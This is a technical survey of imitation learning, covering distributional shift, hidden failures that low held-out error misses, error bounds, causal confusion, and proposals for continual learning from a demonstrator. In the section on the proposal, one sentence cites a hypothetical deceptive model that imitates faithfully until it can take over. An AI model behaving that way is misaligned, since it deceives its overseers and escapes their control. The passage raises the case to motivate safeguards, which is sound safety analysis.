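# Distributional shift and hidden failures in imitation-learned agents, and whether continual learning detects them

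## Imitation, distributional shift and hidden failure

Imitation learning builds an agent, such as the control program of a robot or car, from examples of the behaviour its makers want. Sensors record a demonstrator, a person or system that already does the task, capturing each situation and the action that followed. A learning algorithm then fits a policy to the recording, which is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. The agent that acts on the fitted policy is the imitator. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes the demonstrator as typically a human operator, though it can also be an existing control program, historical data or a mix of several experts. Engineers use imitation when showing a task is easier than defining a score for it, or when letting a machine experiment would be expensive or dangerous.

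The plainest version is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem. The engineers collect a fixed set of demonstrations, choose a family of policies (today usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ) and tune the parameters until the policy predicts the recorded actions well. For a policy that outputs probabilities, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, give the quantity to minimise. In slightly simplified form it is

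$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)]$$

where D is the set of demonstrations, s a situation and a the action the demonstrator chose in it. The penalty grows as the policy gives less probability to what the demonstrator actually did. To check the result, engineers keep some demonstrations back from training and measure how far the policy departs from them. That figure is the held-out error. In most of machine learning a low held-out error is good news, because the cases the system will meet later resemble the ones its makers kept back.

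A policy can have a low held-out error and still fail when it controls a car. Suppose a camera records a human driver at ten frames a second for ten minutes, which makes 6,000 frames, and the driver switches between throttle and brake 60 times. A policy that always repeats the previous action will be wrong in 60 frames, so its held-out error is 1%. If that policy controls a car stopped at a red light, the car will never move after the light turns green, because the policy will keep repeating its last action, which was to brake.

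That policy is only a mild exaggeration of real ones. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a car that learns from a human how to handle a yellow light. The previous action predicts the current one almost all the time, so the learner comes to rely on it. Once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. They cite reports of the same problem from several self-driving projects, in steering as well as braking.

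Two averages come apart in this example. Write π* for the demonstrator's policy, π for the imitator's, and ρ for the spread of situations that a policy leads to when it is in control. Counting disagreements, the two are

$$\text{held-out error} = \Pr_{s\sim\rho_{\pi^*}}[\pi(s)\neq\pi^*(s)], \qquad \text{error in use} = \Pr_{s\sim\rho_{\pi}}[\pi(s)\neq\pi^*(s)].$$

The formula inside the brackets is the same on both sides, but the left side applies it to the demonstrator's situations and the right side to the imitator's own. The repeating policy scores 1% on the left, but on the right it is wrong in every frame in which the driver would have pulled away. The gap also appears outside toy cases. Gao and colleagues draw the same lesson from robomimic, a study of six learning algorithms on five simulated and three real manipulation tasks, where low error on recorded data did not guarantee that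 the robot finished the task.

### Two sources of distributional shift

Distributional shift is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in deployment. It has two sources, which need different remedies.

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) divide each step an agent takes into five parts that can change: where it starts, what it observes, how the system turns its policy into actions, how the world responds, and what reward follows. For a car, changes in the first four might be a new town, a dirty lens, a lag in the brake controller and a wet road. A cloned driver has no reward, although its mistakes can still become more serious. The breakdown is mainly useful for preventing overly broad claims. In their own experiments and in the published benchmarks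 they re-examined, the ranking of methods depended on which part had changed, so testing a system in fog doesn't show that it copes with ice.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When they blocked part of its view during a set of household tasks, without changing the model, its success rate fell from 57% to 17%. Under this kind of shift, the robot can begin plausibly before it fails. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses another possible cause of failure, in which a cloned policy relies on an imperfect measurement of a hidden variable. Such a policy can predict the demonstrator's actions very well in training but become brittle when the relationship between the measurement and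 the hidden variable changes. For example, a car that judged how wet the road was from the speed of its wipers would have this problem if the wipers were replaced with a different kind.

The other source of distributional shift is the imitator itself. In self-induced shift, the imitator's own actions lead it to states the demonstrator seldom visited, even if nothing in the world has changed. The driver in the example never sat at a green light for twenty seconds with a foot on the brake, so the recording doesn't show how to get out of that position. Small errors can thus lead to more errors and take the imitator further from the demonstrations.

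*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) shows the effect in a robot version of Klask, a table-top game in which each player steers a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. A policy cloned from 80,000 time steps of human play learned to track the ball and react when it changed direction. But after a collision pushed the peg somewhere unfamiliar, the peg drifted to the wall and stayed near it, a region the human players hardly used. The researchers then cloned policies from synthetic demonstrations, using between 80,000 and 5 million steps. At every dataset size, the policy finished on average about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert. That gap matters little in a board game, and the diagnosis rests on maps of where the peg spent its time, since the researchers had not yet tested a fix. Still, sixty times more data of the same kind did not narrow the gap, as one would expect if the missing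 examples are of states the expert does not visit.

Writers differ on whether to call self-induced shift "distributional shift". Wibowo and colleagues keep the term for cases where one of the five parts has changed, and count a policy that wanders into thinly covered territory as a problem of data coverage. Work on imitation generally uses the wider sense, often under the statisticians' term "covariate shift", and that sense is convenient here because both kinds of shift cause trouble for the imitator. The narrower sense is still useful because the remedies differ. If the road is wet, someone can record driving on wet roads, but if the imitator's own actions take it to strange places, the demonstrator has to be present, in some form, where the imitator ends up. In practice the two kinds of shift also combine, as when a dirty lens causes the first wrong turn and that turn leads to a street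 nobody recorded.

### What makes a failure hidden

A hidden failure is a fault that causes harmful behaviour in deployment but leaves held-out error low, as with the stuck car. "Hidden" means only that held-out error doesn't reveal the fault. A single lap of a test track would expose the stuck car's fault, though other faults would go undetected for many laps.

Such faults are possible because a system can predict a given set of examples well in more than one way. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argues that two neural networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs. It concludes that standard testing cannot assure the safety of widely deployed general systems. The argument leaves open how often these differences are harmful.

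Ordinary errors, unlike hidden failures, show up in testing. If the cloned car brakes at green lights in the held-out recordings, the error rate rises and the engineers see it before anyone rides in the car. The OpenVLA result includes both kinds of failure. The robot failed 43% of the time with a clear view, which any tester would notice, but testing only with a clear view could not reveal that its success rate fell by a further 40 percentage points under occlusion.

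Lack of skill is harder to distinguish from distributional shift. An imitator's network may be too small, or its camera too poor, to judge gaps in traffic as well as the demonstrator does. It will then merge badly everywhere, including in held-out recordings of merging, so testing on those recordings will detect the failure. The Klask policy, however, had the skill to follow the ball and failed only from positions it reached by its own play. I think the distinction is less clear when the recordings contain no merging at all.

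The held-out data contains no merging, so held-out error stays low no matter how the imitator would drive on a slip road. An accident there reflects a lack of skill and is also a hidden failure.

An imitator that faithfully copies a bad demonstrator also combines low held-out error with poor behaviour. If a driver rolls through stop signs, a car trained to imitate that driver will do the same. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that even perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can perform badly. To distinguish this from a hidden failure, we can ask what the demonstrator would have done in the same situation. If the demonstrator would have done the same thing, the imitator has not failed at imitation, and asking the demonstrator again will only confirm the bad habit. Correcting it requires information from another source. Gammelli and colleagues,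 for example, describe ranking the demonstrations by the reward they earned and training only on the best of them, which requires someone to have defined a reward.

### Learning that goes on after deployment

Behavioural cloning learns only from recorded demonstrations, whereas continual learning from a demonstrator continues training during deployment, using the demonstrator's answers or corrections in situations the imitator meets. In a query, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action, while in an intervention, the demonstrator or a supervisor takes control unasked. Gammelli and colleagues describe a simple loop that allows both. At each step, the agent estimates its confidence in the current situation. If the estimate falls below a threshold, or if the expert judges that help is necessary, the expert supplies the action. The algorithm then adds the new situation and action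 to the data and retrains the policy.

Many researchers use "continual learning" more broadly. In the sense Gao and colleagues adopt, it means gaining new abilities through successive changes while keeping the old ones. Its tests measure whether earlier learning helps with new tasks and how much performance on old tasks declines. This kind of learning doesn't require a demonstrator. A robot could learn ten new chores from stored data and forget none of them, yet have no way of finding out that it had put a knife where its owner never would.

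Reinforcement learning after deployment instead learns from outcomes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method for improving a shared policy from the recorded attempts of 96 robots and the results of those attempts, without further expert demonstrations or corrective actions. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) added human corrections to the robots' own attempts, but the policy was updated to improve task success rather than agreement with the human. The policy, shared by 16 two-armed robots working on eight tasks, reached an average success rate of 95%.

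The difference matters for safety in two ways. First, an agent sees an outcome only after it has acted, when any harm is already done, whereas a demonstrator can answer before it acts. Second, an agent that optimises for success may find actions the demonstrator would never choose. Some of these will be improvements, but any reassurance that came from copying a trustworthy person no longer applies to them.

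### The proposal and its premises

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized the case for continual learning from a demonstrator. People probably cannot write a reward by hand that captures what they want, so one option is to have the agent imitate a human. As long as it imitates faithfully, it is as safe as that human. But training usually ends before deployment, and an agent that copies the human faithfully in training situations may fail catastrophically in others. Shah's example is a deceptive model that imitates until it has enough power to take over. In this argument, one solution is never to stop training, so that the agent is constantly learning from the demonstrator.

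Shah attached two conditions. The agent must ask for help less often over time, or the demonstrator might as well do the work. It must also never do something the demonstrator would not have done, because a single such action could be arbitrarily bad. Shah was discussing an imitator that asks for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree, a design that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) later published in a journal.

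The second condition makes the proposal more demanding. Watching a deployed agent and training away the faults that appear would be enough for a robot that sometimes drops a cup, but it would not help with a fault that causes a disaster the first time it appears. To prevent that kind of fault, the agent has to recognise its own uncertainty and ask before it acts. This stronger version of the proposal depends on six premises.

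1. The demonstrator is safe enough. How safe that is depends on the harm in question. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans would pose an extinction risk. For that purpose the demonstrator must be someone who would not bring about extinction, a far lower bar than a driver who never speeds.

2. A detectable sign precedes the harmful act. Something that the imitator or a supervisor can observe has to differ from normal operation, early enough to prompt a query or an intervention.

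3. The demonstrator answers in time and well. Spencer and colleagues point out that live queries can ask a person for fast, mentally taxing control decisions without the usual feel of being in control.

4. Asking and waiting do no harm. In the discussion under the 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy adopted the assumption that a query cannot make safe behaviour unsafe, and added that it should be questioned. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised the possibility that many such systems might all stop and wait at the same moment.

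5. The questions are few enough to afford. The count includes questions that turn out to have been unnecessary, since the demonstrator's time goes on those too.

6. Updating on the answers repairs the fault without causing others. The correction has to carry over to the situations where the fault would recur, and the behaviour that was already sound has to survive the update.

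## Small errors that lead to unfamiliar states

Because of self-induced shift, an imitator that errs in one action out of a thousand can lose far more than a thousandth of what the demonstrator achieves. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived an upper bound on this loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

### The quadratic bound

Take a task of T steps. Each step has a cost between 0, when all is well, and 1, which is as bad as a step can be. J(π) is the expected total cost when policy π is in control. Let ε be the held-out error, counted in disagreements. To keep the argument short, assume the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the 2010 result as

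$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

If the demonstrator and the imitator each do the task from the same starting state, with the same random outcomes in the environment, their runs are identical until the imitator first disagrees. Until then, the imitator meets only states that the demonstrator also meets, so held-out error is a fair guide to its behaviour. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the imitator disagrees in the state the demonstrator reaches at step t. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most $e_t$. Since ε is the average of $e_1, \dots, e_T$, these values add up to Tε.

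From the first disagreement on, held-out error gives no information about what the imitator will do. So assume the worst: step t and every later step cost 1, where the demonstrator's would have cost 0. That makes T − t + 1 spoiled steps, and

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the agent can make its first error, and the other from the number of steps that error can affect.

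The derivation makes no assumption about whether the agent can recover from an error, so its bound is very pessimistic, but it does assume a limit on the harm from any one step. If that limit were 1,000 instead of 1, the bound would be 1,000 times larger. If a single action could be arbitrarily harmful, as Shah worried, a low error rate would put no limit on the expected harm.

For an imitator that never recovers, the expected cost is easy to calculate exactly. Suppose ε is 0.001 at every step. Step t is bad unless the imitator got all of the first t actions right, which has probability 0.999^t. The expected number of bad steps is therefore

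$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-0.999^{\,t}\right).$$

| Steps in the task | Bad steps with no recovery | Bad steps if an error spoils only its own step | The bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |

Lengthening the task from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. The growth slows in longer tasks because the number of bad steps can't exceed the length of the task. At 1,000 steps the bound equals that length, so every possible result satisfies it.

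The average loss in the shorter tasks is about half the bound, because when an error is equally likely at any step, half the task remains after it on average. Errors at the start cause larger losses. The lecture slides *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) give an example with three states. The right action in the starting state leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the wrong action leads to a state that gives no reward. The imitator chooses wrongly at the start with probability Tε, which is 10% for a task of 100 steps, and makes no other error in the states the demonstrator visits. Its held-out error is still 0.1%. But one time in ten it loses the reward from 99 steps, so its average loss is 9.9, close to the bound of 10.

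### Mistakes that can be undone

Many mistakes do less damage than this. A car that drifts a little to the left can steer back. Ross and colleagues capture the difference with a number u, which measures recoverability. Suppose the imitator takes one wrong action and the demonstrator then takes over for the rest of the task. The largest extra cost this could cause, in any state the imitator reaches, is

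$$u = \max_{s,a}\,\big[\,Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi^*(s))\,\big],$$

where Q(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and leaving everything after that to the demonstrator. If the driver can bring the car back within three steps, u is about 3. If the car has gone over a cliff, u is about as large as the number of steps left.

When u is small, the cost can grow in proportion to T. The proof replaces the demonstrator with the imitator one step at a time. Compare a run in which the imitator acts for the first t − 1 steps with one in which it acts for the first t, with the demonstrator finishing the task in both. Only one action separates them. If the imitator agrees with the demonstrator on that action, the expected costs are equal, and if it disagrees, the cost rises by at most u. Adding up all T replacements gives

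$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon',$$

where ε′ is the error in use, measured in the imitator's own states. With u = 3 and ε′ = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.3 over 100 steps and 0.6 over 200.

Here ε′, the imitator's error in use, has replaced ε, its held-out error. In the worked example, a human driver might have been able to return the car to its lane within three steps, so that u was 3 throughout, but the imitator never did so. If every bad step was a disagreement with the demonstrator, the imitator's error in use was 4.9% over 100 steps and 9.4% over 200, while its held-out error stayed at 0.1%. For the cost to grow only linearly, a way back must exist and the imitator must have learned to take it. Demonstrations seldom show the way back, but the DAgger algorithm can supply examples by asking the demonstrator what to do in the states the imitator reaches. This doesn't help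 where no way back exists, as at the cliff.

The ability to recover from mistakes also affects how to measure a task's length. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) recommends reading T as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can affect what follows, rather than as the number of actions. An hour's drive in which every wobble fades within seconds has a shorter effective horizon than a two-minute procedure in which mistakes can't be undone.

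### Longer tasks without the quadratic cost

Ross and Bagnell's bound assumes a given error rate per action and doesn't specify how many demonstrations it takes to reach that rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) started from the number of demonstrations and found that, under certain conditions, behavioural cloning doesn't have to get worse as tasks get longer.

Their learner is ordinary behavioural cloning with the penalty given earlier, known as the logarithmic loss. The world's responses are the same whichever policy the learner considers, so minimising this loss over the recordings amounts to choosing the policy under which the complete recorded runs are most probable. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the guarantee. Suppose there are n independent demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate policies,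 and suppose the demonstrator's own policy is in the set, an assumption called realizability. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here P^π is the distribution of complete runs under policy π, and D²_H is the squared Hellinger distance. This distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 2 when they have no run in common. The task's length does not appear on the right-hand side.

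Let R be the largest total reward a run can earn. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for deterministic demonstrators: the imitator's expected reward falls short by at most a constant times R times the squared distance between its runs and the demonstrator's. On a task that ends in a pass or fail, R is 1 however long the task lasts, so the bound doesn't grow with length. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T. For that second case, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) gives bounds of order T log|Π|/n for a deterministic demonstrator and T√(log|Π|/n) for one that acts partly at random. Earlier analyses, which counted disagreements, gave order T²/n.

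This is compatible with the quadratic bound, T²ε, because ε can shrink as the task gets longer. A longer demonstration contains more recorded actions, so if one rule governs all the steps, the same number of demonstrations can determine that rule more precisely. Suppose that, in the worked example, doubling the task to 200 steps also halved the error rate ε to 0.0005. The expected number of bad steps would then be 9.7, about twice the original 4.9 instead of four times.

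The result therefore depends on the policy using the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, Π would grow with T and the advantage would disappear. The guarantee also covers only self-induced shift, because it assumes that the imitator and demonstrator act in the same environment. Realizability is the most doubtful condition for a robot copying a person.

### Demonstrators the imitator cannot match

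In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) looked at recordings of people steering a simulated robot arm to open a drawer. On reaching the handle, the people paused for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip. A policy that chooses each action from the current image alone cannot tell how long the arm has already waited. This is a failure of realizability, because the policy can at best wait with some probability and move otherwise. Such a policy departed from the demonstrations at the handle and ended up in unfamiliar states.

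Rohatgi and colleagues show that error again grows with length in such cases. If the closest available policy lies at squared Hellinger distance m from the demonstrator, cloning with the logarithmic loss can settle on a policy at a squared distance of order Tm, and more demonstrations do not fix this. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including those used in interactive imitation, has the same factor of T in the worst case. A different estimator avoids the growth but requires too much computation to be practical. For one simple family of sequence models, they prove under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth entirely.

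The problem is even worse when the demonstrator sometimes slips. Sriraman and colleagues consider a demonstrator that acts at random with probability η at each step, and an imitator that aims to do as well as the demonstrator would without the slips. Once η exceeds roughly 1/T, the number of recordings needed grows like (1 − η)^−T. One intuition is that a recording of T steps contains no slips with probability (1 − η)^T. If the demonstrator slips on 5% of steps, about one recording in 169 is free of slips for a task of 100 steps, and about one in 28,500 for a task of 200. If the learner can query the same unreliable demonstrator in the states the learner reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only about as fast as T². The main comparison assumes that the learner knows how often and in what way the demonstrator slips.

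That strong theoretical reason to keep the demonstrator available doesn't hold for every kind of imitation. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studied students too limited to reproduce their teacher, and measured the mismatch on the student's own runs. Recordings of the teacher were enough to reach the best possible learning rate, provided they included the probabilities the teacher gave to its actions. Querying the teacher on the student's runs could even mislead the learner. In the paper's counterexample, a bad policy keeps visiting a state that a good policy almost never reaches but would handle badly. The good policy looks worse when judged on the bad policy's runs, so the learner keeps the bad one.

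Their guarantees require the teacher to give some probability to everything a student might do. This is plausible when one language model learns from another. But a careful driver gives no probability to steering into oncoming traffic, so the guarantees do not cover an imitator that might do so.

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Counting disagreements works for a choice between throttle and brake, but not for a steering angle, which a learner never matches exactly. Two policies that differ by a hundredth of a degree everywhere disagree in every state, so ε is 1 and the bounds above are useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains that the 2024 guarantee has the same problem, because no learner can get close to a deterministic demonstrator in Hellinger distance when actions are continuous. Theory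 for robots therefore has to measure how far apart two actions are.

By that measure, the worst case is much worse than quadratic. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed problems in which every smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in use than on the demonstrator's states, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the effect of any disturbance to the system dies away exponentially fast.

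Their construction uses two versions of a system, each with its own demonstrator. The learner cannot use the recordings to tell the two versions apart. Each demonstrator's corrections keep its own system steady but would destabilise the other. To copy the demonstrator closely, the learner has to commit to a pattern of corrections, and any pattern it picks amplifies small errors in one of the two versions. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands did worse than the learned policies at first but eventually did better than all of them.

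The paper also describes ways to avoid exponential growth in error. Plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. More complicated policies can also help, such as those that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking). But if disturbances grow on their own instead of fading, no method that relies only on recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

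These are constructed worst cases, so they don't show that ordinary robots behave this way. Lazzati and colleagues come closer to practice. They prove that the loss of a policy choosing one action at a time can grow like 2^T, and that executing k actions from one observation reduces this to (k + 1)^(T/k). A policy that chooses each action from an observation k steps old gets the same improvement, because the older observation predates some of the drift and so looks more like the demonstrations.

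On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, the one-action policy succeeded 69% of the time, the chunked policy 89% and the delayed policy 94%. Reduced drift accounts for only part of the gain, since chunked and delayed policies can also reproduce pauses like the one at the drawer. When a command sets the position the arm should move to, as on some robots, the estimated growth for the one-action policy is about T² instead of 2^T.

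Another approach is to round continuous actions to a finite list, which makes the logarithmic loss usable again. Cao and Xie show that the harm from rounding grows only polynomially with T if the system is stable and the policy is smooth, meaning that it gives similar action probabilities in nearby states. Rounding each part of the action into fixed bins tends to keep the policy smooth. A learned rounding scheme can be very accurate on the demonstrator's data and still break this condition, which can lead to large losses when the policy is deployed.

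### Why held-out error misses the failure

Held-out error is measured only on states the demonstrator visited, so holding out more recordings doesn't reveal the failure. In Janson's example, no demonstration includes the state with no reward. In the worked example, held-out error is 0.1% whether the task has 100 steps or 200.

Bagnell describes a policy that steered a car in a racing game from images of the screen. Its held-out error was close to its training error, so it had not just memorised the recordings. Yet it failed three or four times a lap, and it kept failing several times a lap however much training data it had. Lazzati and colleagues found the same pattern in several manipulation tasks, where the one-action policy predicted held-out actions about as well as the best delayed policy, but chunking still raised the success rate substantially. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023)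 cites earlier observations that the cloning loss is a poor proxy for the reward a policy earns when it is run, and studies how that reward swings between versions of a policy saved close together in training.

A closed-loop test, in which the imitator acts and meets the consequences, can reveal the failure because the failure occurs without an unusual trigger. One lap was enough in the racing game. Rarer errors take more runs to find. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, a run of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of containing an error. Ten such runs would all be error-free 37% of the time, and thirty would all be error-free 5% of the time.

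Each run also has to be long enough. Ten-step runs can reveal that errors happen, but if the first error has lasting effects, they can't show more than ten of the resulting bad steps. In the drawer recording that Lazzati and colleagues analysed, the pause came at about step 80, so a test that stopped at step 50 would have missed it.

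## Demonstrations that fit more than one policy

Some faults occur without an earlier mistake to trigger them. Two policies can choose the same action in every demonstration but different actions elsewhere, in which case the demonstrations provide no evidence about which policy is right.

Take a robot that learns to grasp a cup from recordings in which a bowl always stands 20 cm to the right of the cup. Let x be the cup's position and y the bowl's, so that y = x + 20 in every recording. The person in the recordings reaches for x. For any number λ, a robot matches every recording if it reaches for

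$$\lambda x + (1-\lambda)(y-20).$$

At λ = 1 the robot uses only the cup's position, and at λ = 0 only the bowl's. If someone moves the bowl another 10 cm to the right, the robot misses the cup by 10(1 − λ) cm. *CIVIL* (2025), which uses the same cup and bowl, shows that when positions are correlated in this way, infinitely many linear policies produce identical actions in training. No number of further recordings of the same kind would narrow down λ, but one recording with the bowl in a different position relative to the cup would rule out every value except 1.

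When several policies match the demonstrations, something other than the data determines which one training produces. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, point to chance, such as the random values a network starts from, and to inductive biases, which are tendencies of a network's design and training method to favour certain kinds of solution.

The robot that goes by the bowl relies on a wrong cue, meaning that its actions depend on something that didn't influence the demonstrator's. An agent can also pursue a wrong aim, acting competently towards an outcome other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues define this by behaviour, so the agent doesn't need to have an internal representation of a goal. The distinction affects how to repair an agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model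 of how the world responds. Improving that model would make a clumsy agent less clumsy, but it could make an agent with a wrong aim better at pursuing it.

### The brake light and the previous action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of a wrong cue. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but one receives images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well on the road. The network with the dashboard has learned to brake only when the light is on. Since the light is an effect of braking, it stays off until someone brakes, so the car never starts braking. Relying on the light amounts to repeating the previous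 action, as the stuck car did.

Besides giving the brake light illustration, de Haan and colleagues trained imitators on two simulated control tasks (MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and Hopper, a one-legged robot) and on three Atari games. In one condition, the imitator's input included the previous action, as an extra number in the control tasks or a symbol drawn on the screen in the Atari games. In the other, the extra number was random noise and the screen had no symbol. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

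All the imitators reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the rewards of imitators trained without the previous action as input approached the demonstrator's, while those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator given the previous action had a lower held-out loss than the one without it but earned a lower reward.

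The paper also reprinted 2019 results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who used behavioral cloning to train two policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one policy received the car's recent positions as input.

| | With position history | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
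| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Choosing between these policies by held-out error would have meant picking the one that crashed nearly twice as often, although collision counts varied widely.

Closer statistical study of the recordings would not have exposed the cue either. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the demonstrator's current action. The other two parts of the input, which were the real causes of that action, shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits. After the researchers accounted for the previous state and action, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, so a standard test for causes would have rejected the real ones too.

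To fix this, they trained a single network that could work with any subset of its inputs masked, then searched for the right subset. One version of the search ran the masked policies and compared their total rewards. The other asked the demonstrator what to do in the states where the masked policies disagreed most. On MountainCar and Hopper, a few such queries identified the real causes. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar, and tens of thousands on Hopper, to earn similar rewards. But querying did not work on the Atari games. The researchers' explanation was that agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

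### The dispute over causes

Spencer and colleagues rejected this diagnosis in 2021. In causal inference, a confounder misleads an analyst when it is hidden, but the imitator in these experiments could see everything that mattered. Cloning with unlimited data recovers the demonstrator's policy if the imitator sees everything the demonstrator responded to and the recordings cover every combination of inputs. They attributed the gap between held-out error and performance to too little data or too limited a policy. Feedback then widens this gap, because each wrong action becomes part of the input to the next decision.

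The brake light fits this account better than the bowl does. Each time a driver starts to brake, the recording gains a frame in which the light is off and the right action is to brake. Those frames are rare, but they are evidence against relying on the light, and a policy that fits them has to use information from the road. The cup-and-bowl recordings contain no such evidence, so they fail the requirement to cover every combination, no matter how much data there is.

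Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, which lead to different predictions about whether recordings alone can fix the fault.

In the easy regime, the imitator can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. More recordings and a flexible enough network should then fix the fault, and including the previous action in the imitator's input should do no lasting harm.

In what they call the Goldilocks regime, the imitator can't represent the policy exactly, so some error ε remains, but the demonstrator at least occasionally visits every state the imitator will reach. Let C be the largest factor by which the imitator visits any state more often than the demonstrator does. With u again measuring how costly a single mistake is to undo, cloning satisfies

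$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon).$$

For a task of 100 steps with u = 3 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 3 when C is 10. Once C passes about 33, the old quadratic bound of 10 is tighter.

In this regime, engineers with a good simulator can fix the fault without asking the demonstrator for anything more. They run the imitator in the simulator to see which states it reaches, give more weight to the recorded frames from those states, retrain, and repeat. Suppose 0.5% of the recorded frames show the driver at a green light with the brake still on, while the cloned car gets stuck there and spends half its time in that state. Each of those frames then counts 100 times as much as before. With accurate weights, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T.

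In the hard regime, the imitator can't represent the demonstrator's policy and reaches states the demonstrator never visits. Engineers have no frames from those states to reweight, so the error still grows quadratically unless the demonstrator shows what to do in the states the imitator reaches. A problem's regime can depend on the policy's input. If the stuck car's input includes how long it has been waiting, no recording contains the state "green light, brake on, twenty seconds", and the problem moves from the Goldilocks regime to the hard one.

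To support their view, Spencer and colleagues cloned policies on common benchmarks from 25 demonstrations each, with and without the previous action as an input. On MountainCar, the only one of these tasks that de Haan and colleagues had also used, the average score was −105.4 with the previous action and −107.8 without it, against −99.6 for the demonstrator. On a simulated two-legged walker, adding the previous action lowered the score from 5,349 to 4,451, but results varied so much between runs that the difference may be noise. Cloning did so well on most of these tasks that they could not be used to test the reweighting method. The case for the Goldilocks regime is therefore theoretical, and the researchers only speculate that this regime is common in practice.

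They also conceded de Haan and colleagues' point that the imitator can fail even with unlimited data if the demonstrator responds to something the imitator can't see. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied that case in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. In their simplest example, an agent repeatedly chooses among five levers, one of which is correct. The demonstrator knows which one and pulls it 80% of the time. The imitator doesn't know, but after each pull it gets a right-or-wrong signal that is accurate 70% of the time.

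An imitator that learns only from recordings treats its own past actions as if the demonstrator had chosen them. Suppose it pulls lever 1 at random and receives the signal "wrong". A demonstrator would pull lever 1 with probability 0.8 if it were correct and 0.05 if another lever were. The imitator therefore multiplies its odds on lever 1 by 16 because of the pull, then by 0.3/0.7 because of the signal. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in lever 1 rises from 20% to 63%. If it had correctly ignored its own choice, its confidence would have fallen to about 10%.

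In the simulation, the imitator that made this mistake kept pulling its first lever and was still right one time in five after 2,000 steps. The imitator that discounted its own actions eventually matched the demonstrator. Swamy and colleagues prove that interaction with the demonstrator, or with the environment alone, solves such problems when the hidden information can eventually be worked out and early mistakes can be undone.

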